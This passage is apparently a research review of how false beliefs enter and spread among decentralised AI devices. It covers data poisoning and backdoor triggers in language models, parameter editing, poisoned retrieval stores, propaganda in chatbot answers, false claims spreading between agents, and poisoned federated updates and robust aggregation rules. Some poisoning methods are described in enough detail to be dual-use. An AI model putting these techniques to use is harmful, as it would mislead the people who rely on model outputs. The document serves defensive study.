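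However, Souly and colleagues planted triggers, and planting a false belief may take a different number of poisoned documents. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents. Many documents would contradict a claim that a common vaccine is dangerous, so the attacker would probably need more text. Few would contradict an obscure claim, such as one about a particular bend in a road, so the attacker might need very little. The medical experiment tested false beliefs, but it measured a general tendency to spread errors and did not report how many documents it takes to plant one chosen claim.

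Besides training a model on false text, an attacker can change what it produces by editing its parameters directly. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports planting false biomedical facts in a model by altering 1.1% of its parameters, a method tested on a set of 1,025 facts. The model then repeated the errors but maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. A malicious producer who shares whole models or adapters could use this method without leaving any false raw data for a validator to find.

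Little of this research used models as small as those on many devices. Souly and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model that could run on a phone, and poisoning it took the same 250 documents as poisoning their other models. The models that Daly and colleagues have trained for Google are much smaller, so poisoning them may take a different number of documents.

*Friend or Foe?* (2026) examines how adaptation changes a model's response to falsehoods. It compares four openly available models that developers had fine-tuned from the same base for different language communities. Each was questioned in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime narratives, including denial of the atrocities at Bucha. The model adapted for Ukrainian users showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when the question was in Russian, and the model adapted for Russian users rejected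 it most strongly. The mix of training text and the format of the question mattered more than who the model was for. The audit did not involve deliberate poisoning, but it suggests that a device should test an adapter in every language it will use rather than trust the adapter because of its origin.

### Poison in a document store

A device that answers from stored documents usually works in four steps, a method that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation:

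1. The device cuts its documents into passages and computes for each one a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It computes a similar list for the user's question and finds the passages with the closest lists.
3. It places those passages in the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on both.

To affect an answer, a false passage must resemble the question closely enough for the search to select it, and the model must then use it. Attackers can make selection more likely by writing the passage in the words that a user would probably choose. The search offers little protection, because it looks for passages on the right subject, whether or not they are true. *HealthContradict* notes that research on retrieval in medicine has concentrated on relevance, while in practice a search can return sources that contradict each other or what the model learned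 in training.

The number of false passages needed to mislead a device therefore depends on how many accurate passages cover the same subject. If the only passage in a store about a certain bend is false, that passage may be enough. If the store also contains 20 accurate reports about the bend, the false passage has to outrank them or cause the model to ignore them. The total size of the store matters much less, because documents on other subjects do not compete with the false passage for retrieval.

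| | Changed parameters | Stored document |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | 250 documents for a trigger; 0.001% of tokens for more medical errors | Possibly one passage, if nothing reliable covers the question |
| When it has an effect | Whenever the model draws on what it learned, with no source to show | Only when a search retrieves it |
| How long it lasts | Until later training weakens it or the owner restores an older model | Until someone deletes it or better passages outrank it |
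| How to remove it | Retrain, restore a clean version, or perhaps continue training on clean data | Delete the passage or block its source |

A falsehood is easier to remove from a store than from parameters, partly because the device can show its owner which stored passage it used. With parameters, the owner may see only a wrong answer. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), argues that a chatbot's operator can block a bad website while the chatbot is searching, but that once poison is in the parameters "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

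Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

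Lifelong learning could either remove a planted falsehood or preserve it. Continued training might overwrite the falsehood in the same way that catastrophic forgetting destroys useful skills. But engineers design lifelong learning to prevent forgetting, and a method that protects old knowledge is likely to protect false items as well as true ones. If a device uses both routes and trains on its own answers, a falsehood from the store can also enter the parameters, and deleting the stored passage will no longer be enough to remove it.

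### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about whether the Pravda network has changed what chatbots tell people. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit of ten leading chatbots. It found that the chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles* reports that 33.5% of answers in the audit accepted the false story, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. Some answers that rejected a story still cited the network's sites.

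A second audit, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, produced a much lower figure. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini wrote 14 of those 21, based on the published rates. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to Pravda sites, nearly all of them from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the site to support the falsehood. About a third presented it as one of several conflicting reports, which gives it more credibility than it deserves.

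The two headline figures come from different sets of questions. Alyukov and colleagues took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about well-known claims that the press had debunked, and wrote five about narrow details that hardly anyone but Pravda had covered. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions that could get past the chatbots' filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. The Decoder's breakdown counts the two kinds of answer separately, so the last criticism is hard to assess without NewsGuard's scoring rules.

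Their sample also has limits, as they acknowledge. Repeated sessions mostly gave the same answer to the same question, so the 416 answers contain much less information than 416 independent answers would. There were only 13 questions, and replacing three or four of them could have changed the 5% figure considerably.

There is also disagreement about causes. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to questions that Alyukov and colleagues had written to match Pravda stories. They take this as evidence for data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds whatever is left. If grooming had worked, they argue, the sites should also have appeared in answers to broad questions. Hallucination is an unlikely explanation because they found no invented web addresses and several chatbots supported the same claims.

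But propagandists can fill a data void on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research in which hostile states appeared to target such gaps, and Lawfare argues that a story repeated across enough fringe sites can exploit one. A successful campaign of this kind would produce the same pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found, and they accept that they cannot rule it out. They reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and that a network aiming at gaps would be more selective.

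The intentions behind the network matter less to a device that learns from the web than this debate implies, because a false page that fills a gap by accident does the same harm as one placed there deliberately. If the data-void explanation is right, the danger lies in local and specialised subjects that few people write about. These are also the subjects on which one device's experience would be most useful to another.

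Both audits mainly concern the retrieval route. Alyukov and colleagues chose chatbots with built-in web search, and a citation of a Pravda page shows that the chatbot found the page but doesn't show whether its parameters were affected. Blocking the network's own sites would not close this route completely. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts, so a device could pick up the same claims from a site that is unlikely to be blocked.

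To examine the training route, DFRLab looked for the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train many models. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned them, because its method needs a large raw model that only continues a text. The one it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

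Other propaganda gave mixed results in the same test. The researchers entered the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text that the researchers tried. For several sites in a pro-Chinese network, Common Crawl had saved only empty pages, because its crawler does not run the scripts that load their articles. A text's presence in an archive is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned it, and even a model that can recite an article may not endorse it when a user asks. Some developers still exclude propaganda as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 account of a multilingual model, describes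 removing the Pravda network's sites from its training data.

The most recent audit found that chatbots also retrieve propaganda from a source other than Pravda. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The researchers took 50 false narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, and asked the models about them in English, German and French. All five models cited the group favourably at least once. In 16.6% of answers, they endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without warning that a source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. One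 model, GPT-4.1 Mini, cited an article by the group as evidence that human remains were entering the Ukrainian food supply.

OpenAI replied that the model was retired and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its finished product, which has its own safeguards. These are fair objections to a claim about what the public sees in chatbots, but they are less reassuring for decentralised devices. Manufacturers of these devices may well start from a raw or developer version of a model, and would then have to supply the missing safeguards themselves.

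## How falsehoods spread from device to device

Suppose that car A has a faulty temperature sensor, learns that a certain bend never freezes, and shares this in a note. Car B learns from the note. When car C queries B about the bend, B repeats the claim in different words and under its own identity. If C already has A's note, it now holds reports from two vehicles, although only A measured the road. C may then count them as separate observations, treat the claim as better supported, and pass it on. C's report may eventually reach A and appear to confirm the faulty reading.

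This can happen without an attacker. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes the same loop among agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In this loop, agents treat what their peers write as premises, repetition makes a claim look accepted, and unverified claims are stored where other agents find and reuse them.

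Park and Youm's ledger would not expose the repetition. If B reworded A's note or trained an adapter on it, the ledger would list the note and what B produced as unrelated items with different hashes.

### Why counting agreeing devices fails

Agreement is strong evidence when each device has made its own observation. Suppose a bend is equally likely beforehand to be safe or dangerous, and a car reports "safe" at 80% of safe bends and 20% of dangerous ones. One report of "safe" then makes the odds 4 to 1 that the bend is safe. Five independent reports make them 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. If four of the five cars only repeated the fifth car's report, the odds are still 4 to 1. A program that counts confirmations, like the one that merges notes in OpenKAGE, would need information about how each agent came to its claim to tell these cases apart.

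Devices can also make the same mistake without exchanging anything, because they run the same or similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. The average was 60% for 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on their errors more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models will not solve the problem.

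It is less clear how much a shared base model adds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different providers as judges of other models' answers. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on estimating quantities by rough reasoning, and similarly found no clear difference in shared errors between pairs from the same family and other pairs. It could not identify the cause of these errors, which might be similar training text or the questions themselves. A mix of manufacturers may therefore provide less independence than it seems to.

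A standard formula from statistics shows how little extra votes can add. If n votes all have the same correlation c with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent votes. The average error correlation among the three judges was 0.56, so by this formula they are worth about 1.4 independent judges. No number of similar judges would be worth more than 1.8. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar result for majority votes: if errors are positively dependent, some error remains however large the committee.

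Voting can even discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

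These results weaken Soltoggio and colleagues' argument that mistakes by small, separate units do less damage than the failure of one central model that controls a large system. The argument is reasonable when a mistake stays on one device, but when devices have similar models and learn from each other, many of them can fail in the same way at once.

### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one case infects. A simple version for falsehoods is

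R = k × p × (1 − v),

where k is the number of devices that one device reaches, p is the chance that a recipient learns the falsehood and shares it again, and v is the share of transmissions that checks stop. If R is above 1, the falsehood tends to spread. If R is below 1, it eventually dies out.

Suppose k = 8 and p = 0.3. Without checks, each device passes the falsehood to an average of 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 others that share it again. Stopping half of the transmissions lowers R to 1.2, so the falsehood still spreads, but more slowly. Stopping 60% lowers R to 0.96, so the falsehood eventually dies out. The threshold is v = 1 − 1/(kp), which is about 58% in this example.

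| Share of transmissions stopped | R | New devices in the fifth round | Devices affected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | About 80 | Grows until few new devices remain |
| 50% | 1.2 | About 2.5 | Grows until few new devices remain |
| 60% | 0.96 | About 0.8 | About 25 |
| 80% | 0.48 | About 0.03 | About 2 |

All these figures are averages. With half of the transmissions stopped, each of the eight recipients has a 15% chance of learning and re-sharing the falsehood. If those chances are independent, there is a 27% probability that none of the eight does so and the falsehood stops spreading immediately, even though R is 1.2. An R just below 1 gives little protection. At 0.96, a falsehood affects an average of 25 devices, including the first, before it stops spreading.

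The formula also shows why a shared repository is risky. If 1,000 devices download a false item and p is still 0.3, separate checks on each device would have to stop more than 99.6% of transmissions to contain it. A validator who reviews the item before anyone downloads it blocks either all 1,000 downloads or none, and an average value of v doesn't capture this all-or-nothing outcome.

The model leaves out the shape of the network, correction and repeated exposure. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, include all three in a model of agents that send messages in rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the falsehood in round t. In the next round it is

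sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

δ is the chance that an agent drops the falsehood in a given round, and β is the chance that a recipient adopts it from one message sent by an agent that holds it. The first term covers agents that already hold the falsehood and keep it. The second covers agents that adopt it. The product is taken over every agent j that sends messages to i, and it gives the probability that none of those messages succeeds. For example, if β is 0.12 and three of an agent's contacts hold the falsehood, the agent's chance of adopting it in that round is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%.

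When few agents hold the falsehood, it grows if

βρ(A) > δ,

where A is a table of who sends messages to whom and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly that pattern of links amplifies a signal. If every agent listens to k others, ρ(A) equals k. The simple formula is then the special case in which each device passes on a falsehood for only one round (δ = 1) and β equals p(1 − v).

A falsehood is much harder to contain when devices keep it for longer. In the example with 60% of transmissions stopped, βk is 0.96. If devices hold and repeat the falsehood for two rounds on average (δ = 0.5), βk is almost twice δ, so the number of devices holding it grows. Checks would have to stop about 79% of transmissions to prevent this growth.

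This fuller model still assumes that each message has the same, independent chance of success. If a third repetition is more persuasive than the first because it looks like confirmation, the falsehood will spread faster than the equation predicts. The growth condition also fails for a one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero but a falsehood can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues present the condition as a rough guide to early risk, not a calibrated prediction.

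### Experiments with agents that exchange messages

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on false facts among chatting agents. Five agents, using one of three small open models (Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B or Gemma 7B), discussed a fact for three rounds in a shared chat. Beforehand, the researchers had trained one agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, then edited its parameters to replace a fact. One edit replaced the fact that Kenny Lofton played baseball with the claim that he was a footballer.

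By the end of the chat, the unaltered agents gave the false answer in 22% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Invented evidence helped the falsehood spread. On one question set, 42% of the answers from unaltered Vicuna agents were false when the altered agent had been trained in persuasion, compared with 23% when the researchers had only edited the fact. With ten agents instead of five, the figure fell from 42% to 29%.

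Ju and colleagues showed that a falsehood can persist after contact with the device that introduced it has ended. They put the chat histories in a document store and questioned agents that could search it but were no longer in the chat. When the search returned the ten most relevant passages, the agents gave the false answer 26% to 51% of the time. The models were small by today's standards and the agents had no outside source to check against, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

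Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams where one agent's job was to review the others' work.

How the agents were connected affected how fast the error spread. In a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, the error moved one step at a time. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. In a star, where a central agent coordinates the rest, it spread to the others as soon as the central agent adopted it.

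The starting point mattered even more in the star-shaped teams:

| Framework | Error starts at the central agent | Error starts at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% of agents affected | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

A popular supplier would occupy a similar central position in an exchange between devices. The comparison suggests checking such a supplier more thoroughly than a device that few others learn from, although the less popular device can still do damage if the supplier accepts its lesson.

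How a falsehood is presented also affects how far it spreads. Xie and colleagues placed the outdated notice in an agent's instructions, which agents normally follow. When they instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting. The exception was one framework on tasks with strict rules, where the rate was 46.7%. Adding an appeal to authority, such as "per company policy", raised the rate to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. The near-total spread of the notice is therefore closer to a worst case than to what usually happens with an error. The risk still matters for a repository, because a validator's approval could give a false lesson the same kind of authority.

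Agents rarely corrected themselves. Xie and colleagues fitted their equation to the observed spread and estimated that the chance of an agent dropping the falsehood was no more than 2.5% per round in any of the four network shapes. They also argue that late correction is harder. Agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. However, contaminated work would accumulate before a late correction in almost any system, so these figures do not measure how often late corrections fail.

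Outside intervention worked better when it could block messages. Xie and colleagues placed a filter between the agents that split each message into claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and returned contradictory ones to the sender. The filter kept the falsehood out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how much it verified, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. In one combination of framework, attack and setting, the filter's success rate fell to 58%.

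In the same study, detecting false claims without blocking them kept only 3.1% of results clean, barely more than the 2.2% without any defence. In the simple formula, v should therefore count only the transmissions that a check stops, because a warning label that the next device ignores does not reduce R.

### When passing on a claim improves it

Passing text from agent to agent does not always make it worse. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported claims (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

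The researchers also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, preserved 21% as hallucinations, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. But agents also removed or distorted true claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The design makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. Judging from the reported averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third, so LLaMA's low score could reflect the model as well as its position. In a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored between 0.33 and 0.34. That was worse than chains ending with LLaMA but better than GPT-5.3's score of about 0.42 when it went first, so later agents probably did improve the answers somewhat.

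The results of the two 2026 experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments involved different kinds of knowledge. Three different models can check an answer about photosynthesis against what each learned in training, because much has been written about the subject. An agent that reads a notice about its own project's data source has no such knowledge to check it against. The claim that a particular bend never freezes is more like the notice, since most cars have never driven there. Exchanging information may therefore improve devices' common knowledge while spreading errors in their local knowledge. Neither experiment tested this directly, and both used agents that exchanged text without retraining their models.

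### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety in models that learn from the output of other models. It can happen without any particular false claim spreading. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned the next model on its output, and repeated the process. Rare content tended to disappear first, and later models produced nonsense, such as a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails in a passage that began with medieval architecture.

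Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose one driving record in 1,000 mentions ice, and each new model learns from 1,000 records generated by the previous one. The probability that none of those records mentions ice is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once ice has disappeared from the records, later models cannot recover it from each other's output.

Keeping some original data slows this down. When Shumailov and colleagues retained 10% of the original text in each training set, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually add synthetic data to their old data instead of replacing it.

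They proved the difference for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line or plane to data. If each generation replaces all earlier data, and one round of fitting adds an error of c, the error after n rounds is cn, which grows without limit. If each generation adds its data to the existing collection, the error is at most

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = c × π²/6,

or about 1.64c, however many generations follow. Their experiments with models of text, molecules and images also found that accumulating data avoided collapse.

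In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) also studied regression, but found that even a 1% share of synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier proof, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that errors build up over generations, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that more data stops helping.

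Whether a decentralised device accumulates data or replaces it depends largely on storage. A phone with little free space may delete old records as new lessons arrive. A repository could keep original sensor records for many devices, if it labels them so that devices can distinguish them from generated material.

However, preserving original data does not stop an individual falsehood. If car A's faulty readings are among the original records, keeping those records also keeps the error. Checking items one by one may catch a false claim about the bend, but it will not reveal that reports of ice have become rarer, because every remaining item could be true. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because if reports of ice vanish from the shared data, nothing is left to contradict the claim that the bend never freezes.

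## Poisoned model updates and limits on their influence

A car might share a false claim, such as that a certain bend never freezes, through a model update instead of a note. The recipient cannot read the claim in the update's numbers or tell whether the sender computed them from real driving records or invented them. It can, however, compare updates with one another and limit how much any one of them changes its own model.

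Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. A car with a broken sensor and a car under an attacker's control therefore pose the same problem to the recipient, which has to combine the updates without knowing which senders are reliable.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose ten devices each send one number and the recipient takes the mean. Nine devices send 1. An attacker who controls the tenth can make the mean −1 by sending −19, because (9 − 19)/10 = −1. The median, which is the middle value after sorting, stays at 1.

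Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that every weighted average has this weakness. If the recipient gives device i's update Vᵢ a weight of λᵢ, and device n wants the result to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

With ten equal weights of 1/10, this formula gives −19. Lowering the attacker's weight doesn't help unless it falls to zero, because the attacker can compensate by sending a more extreme number. The attacker has to know what the others send to hit an exact target, but it can ruin the model without knowing this. For example, sending −1,000 would drag the mean to about −99.

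Attackers can do much the same with real updates. Wingarz and colleagues describe a typical method, in which the attacker trains on a mixture of genuine and malicious examples, then enlarges the resulting update so that it still has an effect after averaging. They cite research in which a single compromised participant poisoned a shared model in one round. A model slowly recovers once such an attack stops, but a device that went offline after the poisoned round would keep the poisoned version.

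### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median applies the median to each parameter separately. If xᵢₖ is the value that device i sends for parameter k, the recipient uses

gₖ = median(x₁ₖ, …, xₙₖ).

If fewer than half of the n devices are attackers, this value always lies between two values from honest devices.

For the trimmed mean, the recipient sorts the values for each parameter, drops a share β from each end and averages the rest:

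gₖ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)n).

The share β must be at least as large as the share of attackers, or an extreme value could remain after trimming. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both rules and finds that the trimmed mean can achieve a lower error, while the median works under weaker assumptions about the data.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. It needs an estimate of f, the number of attackers, and has three steps:

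1. The recipient computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

For example, suppose five devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −19, and the recipient allows for one attacker. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest other updates. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the recipient keeps it. The update of −19 scores about 796.

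Krum ignores distant updates when it scores each update, because attackers could otherwise work together to get a malicious one chosen. Suppose eight honest devices send 1, one attacker sends −89 and another sends −9. The mean of all ten updates is −9, and the mean of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. A recipient that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others would therefore choose −9. With Krum and f = 2, each score covers only the six nearest updates, so the honest updates score zero and the recipient keeps 1.

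| Rule | Attackers tolerated among n devices | Among 10 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than n/2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the share trimmed from each end, which must be below half | At most 4 |
| Krum | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 | 3 |

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that any aggregation rule needs an honest majority to keep its worst-case error finite relative to the differences among honest devices. No rule can therefore tolerate a larger share of dishonest devices than the median can.

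Tolerating attackers in this sense only means limiting the error, which is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest devices send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send large negative numbers. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the range of honest values but moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the honest mean.

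### Without a server

In peer-to-peer learning, each device combines only the models of its neighbours, the devices it exchanges with directly. An honest majority across the whole network therefore does not protect every device. In a ring of 20 devices, two attackers make up only 10% of the network, but if they are the two neighbours of the same device, they supply every model it receives.

The settings for Krum or the trimmed mean are also hard to choose, because the number of malicious neighbours is unknown and differs from device to device. An attacker can send different models to different neighbours, with no server to detect the discrepancy.

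Poisoned parameters can spread beyond the attacker's neighbours because honest devices absorb them and pass them on. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) measured how much the attackers' positions matter. They simulated 50 devices, five of them malicious, that learned to read handwritten digits from the public MNIST dataset. The honest devices used plain averaging for 30 rounds in networks of six shapes.

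Honest devices lost an average of 13.1 to 19.8 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the network, when the malicious devices sat at random positions and sent distorted models. The loss was 20.5 to 21.3 points when the malicious devices were in the positions with the greatest reach.

The attackers' position in the network made more difference to backdoor attacks. The malicious devices added a small white square to a fifth of their training pictures and labelled those pictures as zeros. In a network with a dense core and a sparse edge, honest devices misread 17.0% of marked digits as zeros when the attackers were placed at random, and 60.6% when they were well placed. Each setting was run only five times, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the gap is large.

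Gabrielli and Tolomei report that well-placed attackers also remained effective against robust aggregation rules. A defence that has passed tests with randomly placed attackers may therefore have succeeded partly because those attackers were poorly placed. This matters for devices because an attacker who can choose which phone or car to compromise has good reason to choose a well-connected one.

### A device's own model as the reference

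A device without a server does have one model that it can trust more than the others, its own. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, use it as the reference in a rule called BALANCE. In each round:

1. Device i trains on its own data, which gives it a model wᵢ, and exchanges models with its neighbours.
2. It accepts a neighbour's model wⱼ only if

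   ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ × e^(−κt/T) × ‖wᵢ‖.

3. It averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own:

   new wᵢ = αwᵢ + (1 − α) × (average of the accepted models).

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w as a vector, t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. The limit tightens over time because models from honest devices should grow more alike during training. Fang and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the permitted distance falls from 30% of the length of the device's own model to about 11%.

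These settings also limit the neighbours' combined influence. If every accepted model lies within 30% of the device's own, so does their average. That average makes up half of the mixed model, so one round can move the device's model by at most 15% of its length at the start and about 5.5% at the end. This limit holds even if every neighbour is malicious, and the device doesn't need to know how many are.

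Fang and colleagues compared BALANCE with eight other rules in a simulated network of 20 devices, each with ten neighbours. Four devices were malicious and used one of seven attacks. The table gives the error of the worst-performing honest device on MNIST. Because MNIST has ten digits, random guessing is wrong about 90% of the time. Devices that trained alone had an error of up to 29%.

| Rule | Error without an attack | Highest error under any of the seven attacks | Backdoor success |
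|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 91% | 100% |
| Krum | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 87% | 72% |
| Median | 14% | 66% | 1% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 1% |

Krum's highest error came from the only attack under which it failed badly, in which malicious devices corrupted the content of their training examples. Its error was 15% or less under the other six attacks.

Another test used motion-sensor records from 30 smartphone users, which are closer to what decentralised devices would learn from. The worst-case error with BALANCE was 4% to 5% under every attack, compared with 10% for Krum and up to 99% for plain averaging. BALANCE also tolerated unreliable connections. When each device in the MNIST test had a 20% chance of dropping out of a round, the error with BALANCE rose to no more than 12%, while Krum's reached 90% under four of the seven attacks.

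The designers ran these tests themselves, on small models and with attacks they selected, though one attack was built specifically to defeat BALANCE. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that honest devices remain connected to one another when the attackers are removed, so it does not cover the surrounded device in the ring.

### Honest devices with unusual data

An honest device whose data differ from everyone else's will send an unusual update, and the recipient may mistake the device for an attacker. This is a problem because other devices may have the most to learn from it.

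Suppose ten cars each send a value for one parameter. Eight send 0 and two send 1, and the recipient wants protection against two attackers. If the two cars that sent 1 are the attackers, the right answer, which is the average of the honest values, is 0. But those two cars may be honest and have driven on ice, while two of the other eight are attackers imitating the majority. The right answer would then be 2/8, or 0.25. The recipient gets the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. If it answers 0, it will be off by 0.25 in the second case.

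No cleverer formula can remove this error, because the numbers don't contain the information needed to decide. In general, if f of n devices may be attackers, Bareilles and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error is at least

f / (n − 2f) × (spread of the honest updates),

where the spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. In the example, the squared error is 0.0625, the spread is 0.1875 and the ratio is exactly 2/6. For ten devices, the minimum ratio is 0.125 with one possible attacker, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. The error can disappear only if the honest devices agree.

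Actual rules may have ratios well above this minimum. With ten devices and two attackers, the minimum is 0.33. Bareilles and colleagues derive bounds that put the ratio for a near-identical version of Krum between 1 and 7.8. For MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates instead of keeping only one, the bounds are 1.3 and 4.4 if the recipient keeps eight updates. Engineers already preferred MultiKrum because it performed better in tests, but Bareilles and colleagues are the first to prove that it is robust.

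Some defences can raise error rates even without an attack when each device holds unusual data. Fang and colleagues repeated their MNIST test with each device holding pictures of only three digits. Without any malicious device, the worst error was 46% with Krum and 56% with the median, compared with 10% for both plain averaging and BALANCE. Under attack, BALANCE's worst error was at most 14%.

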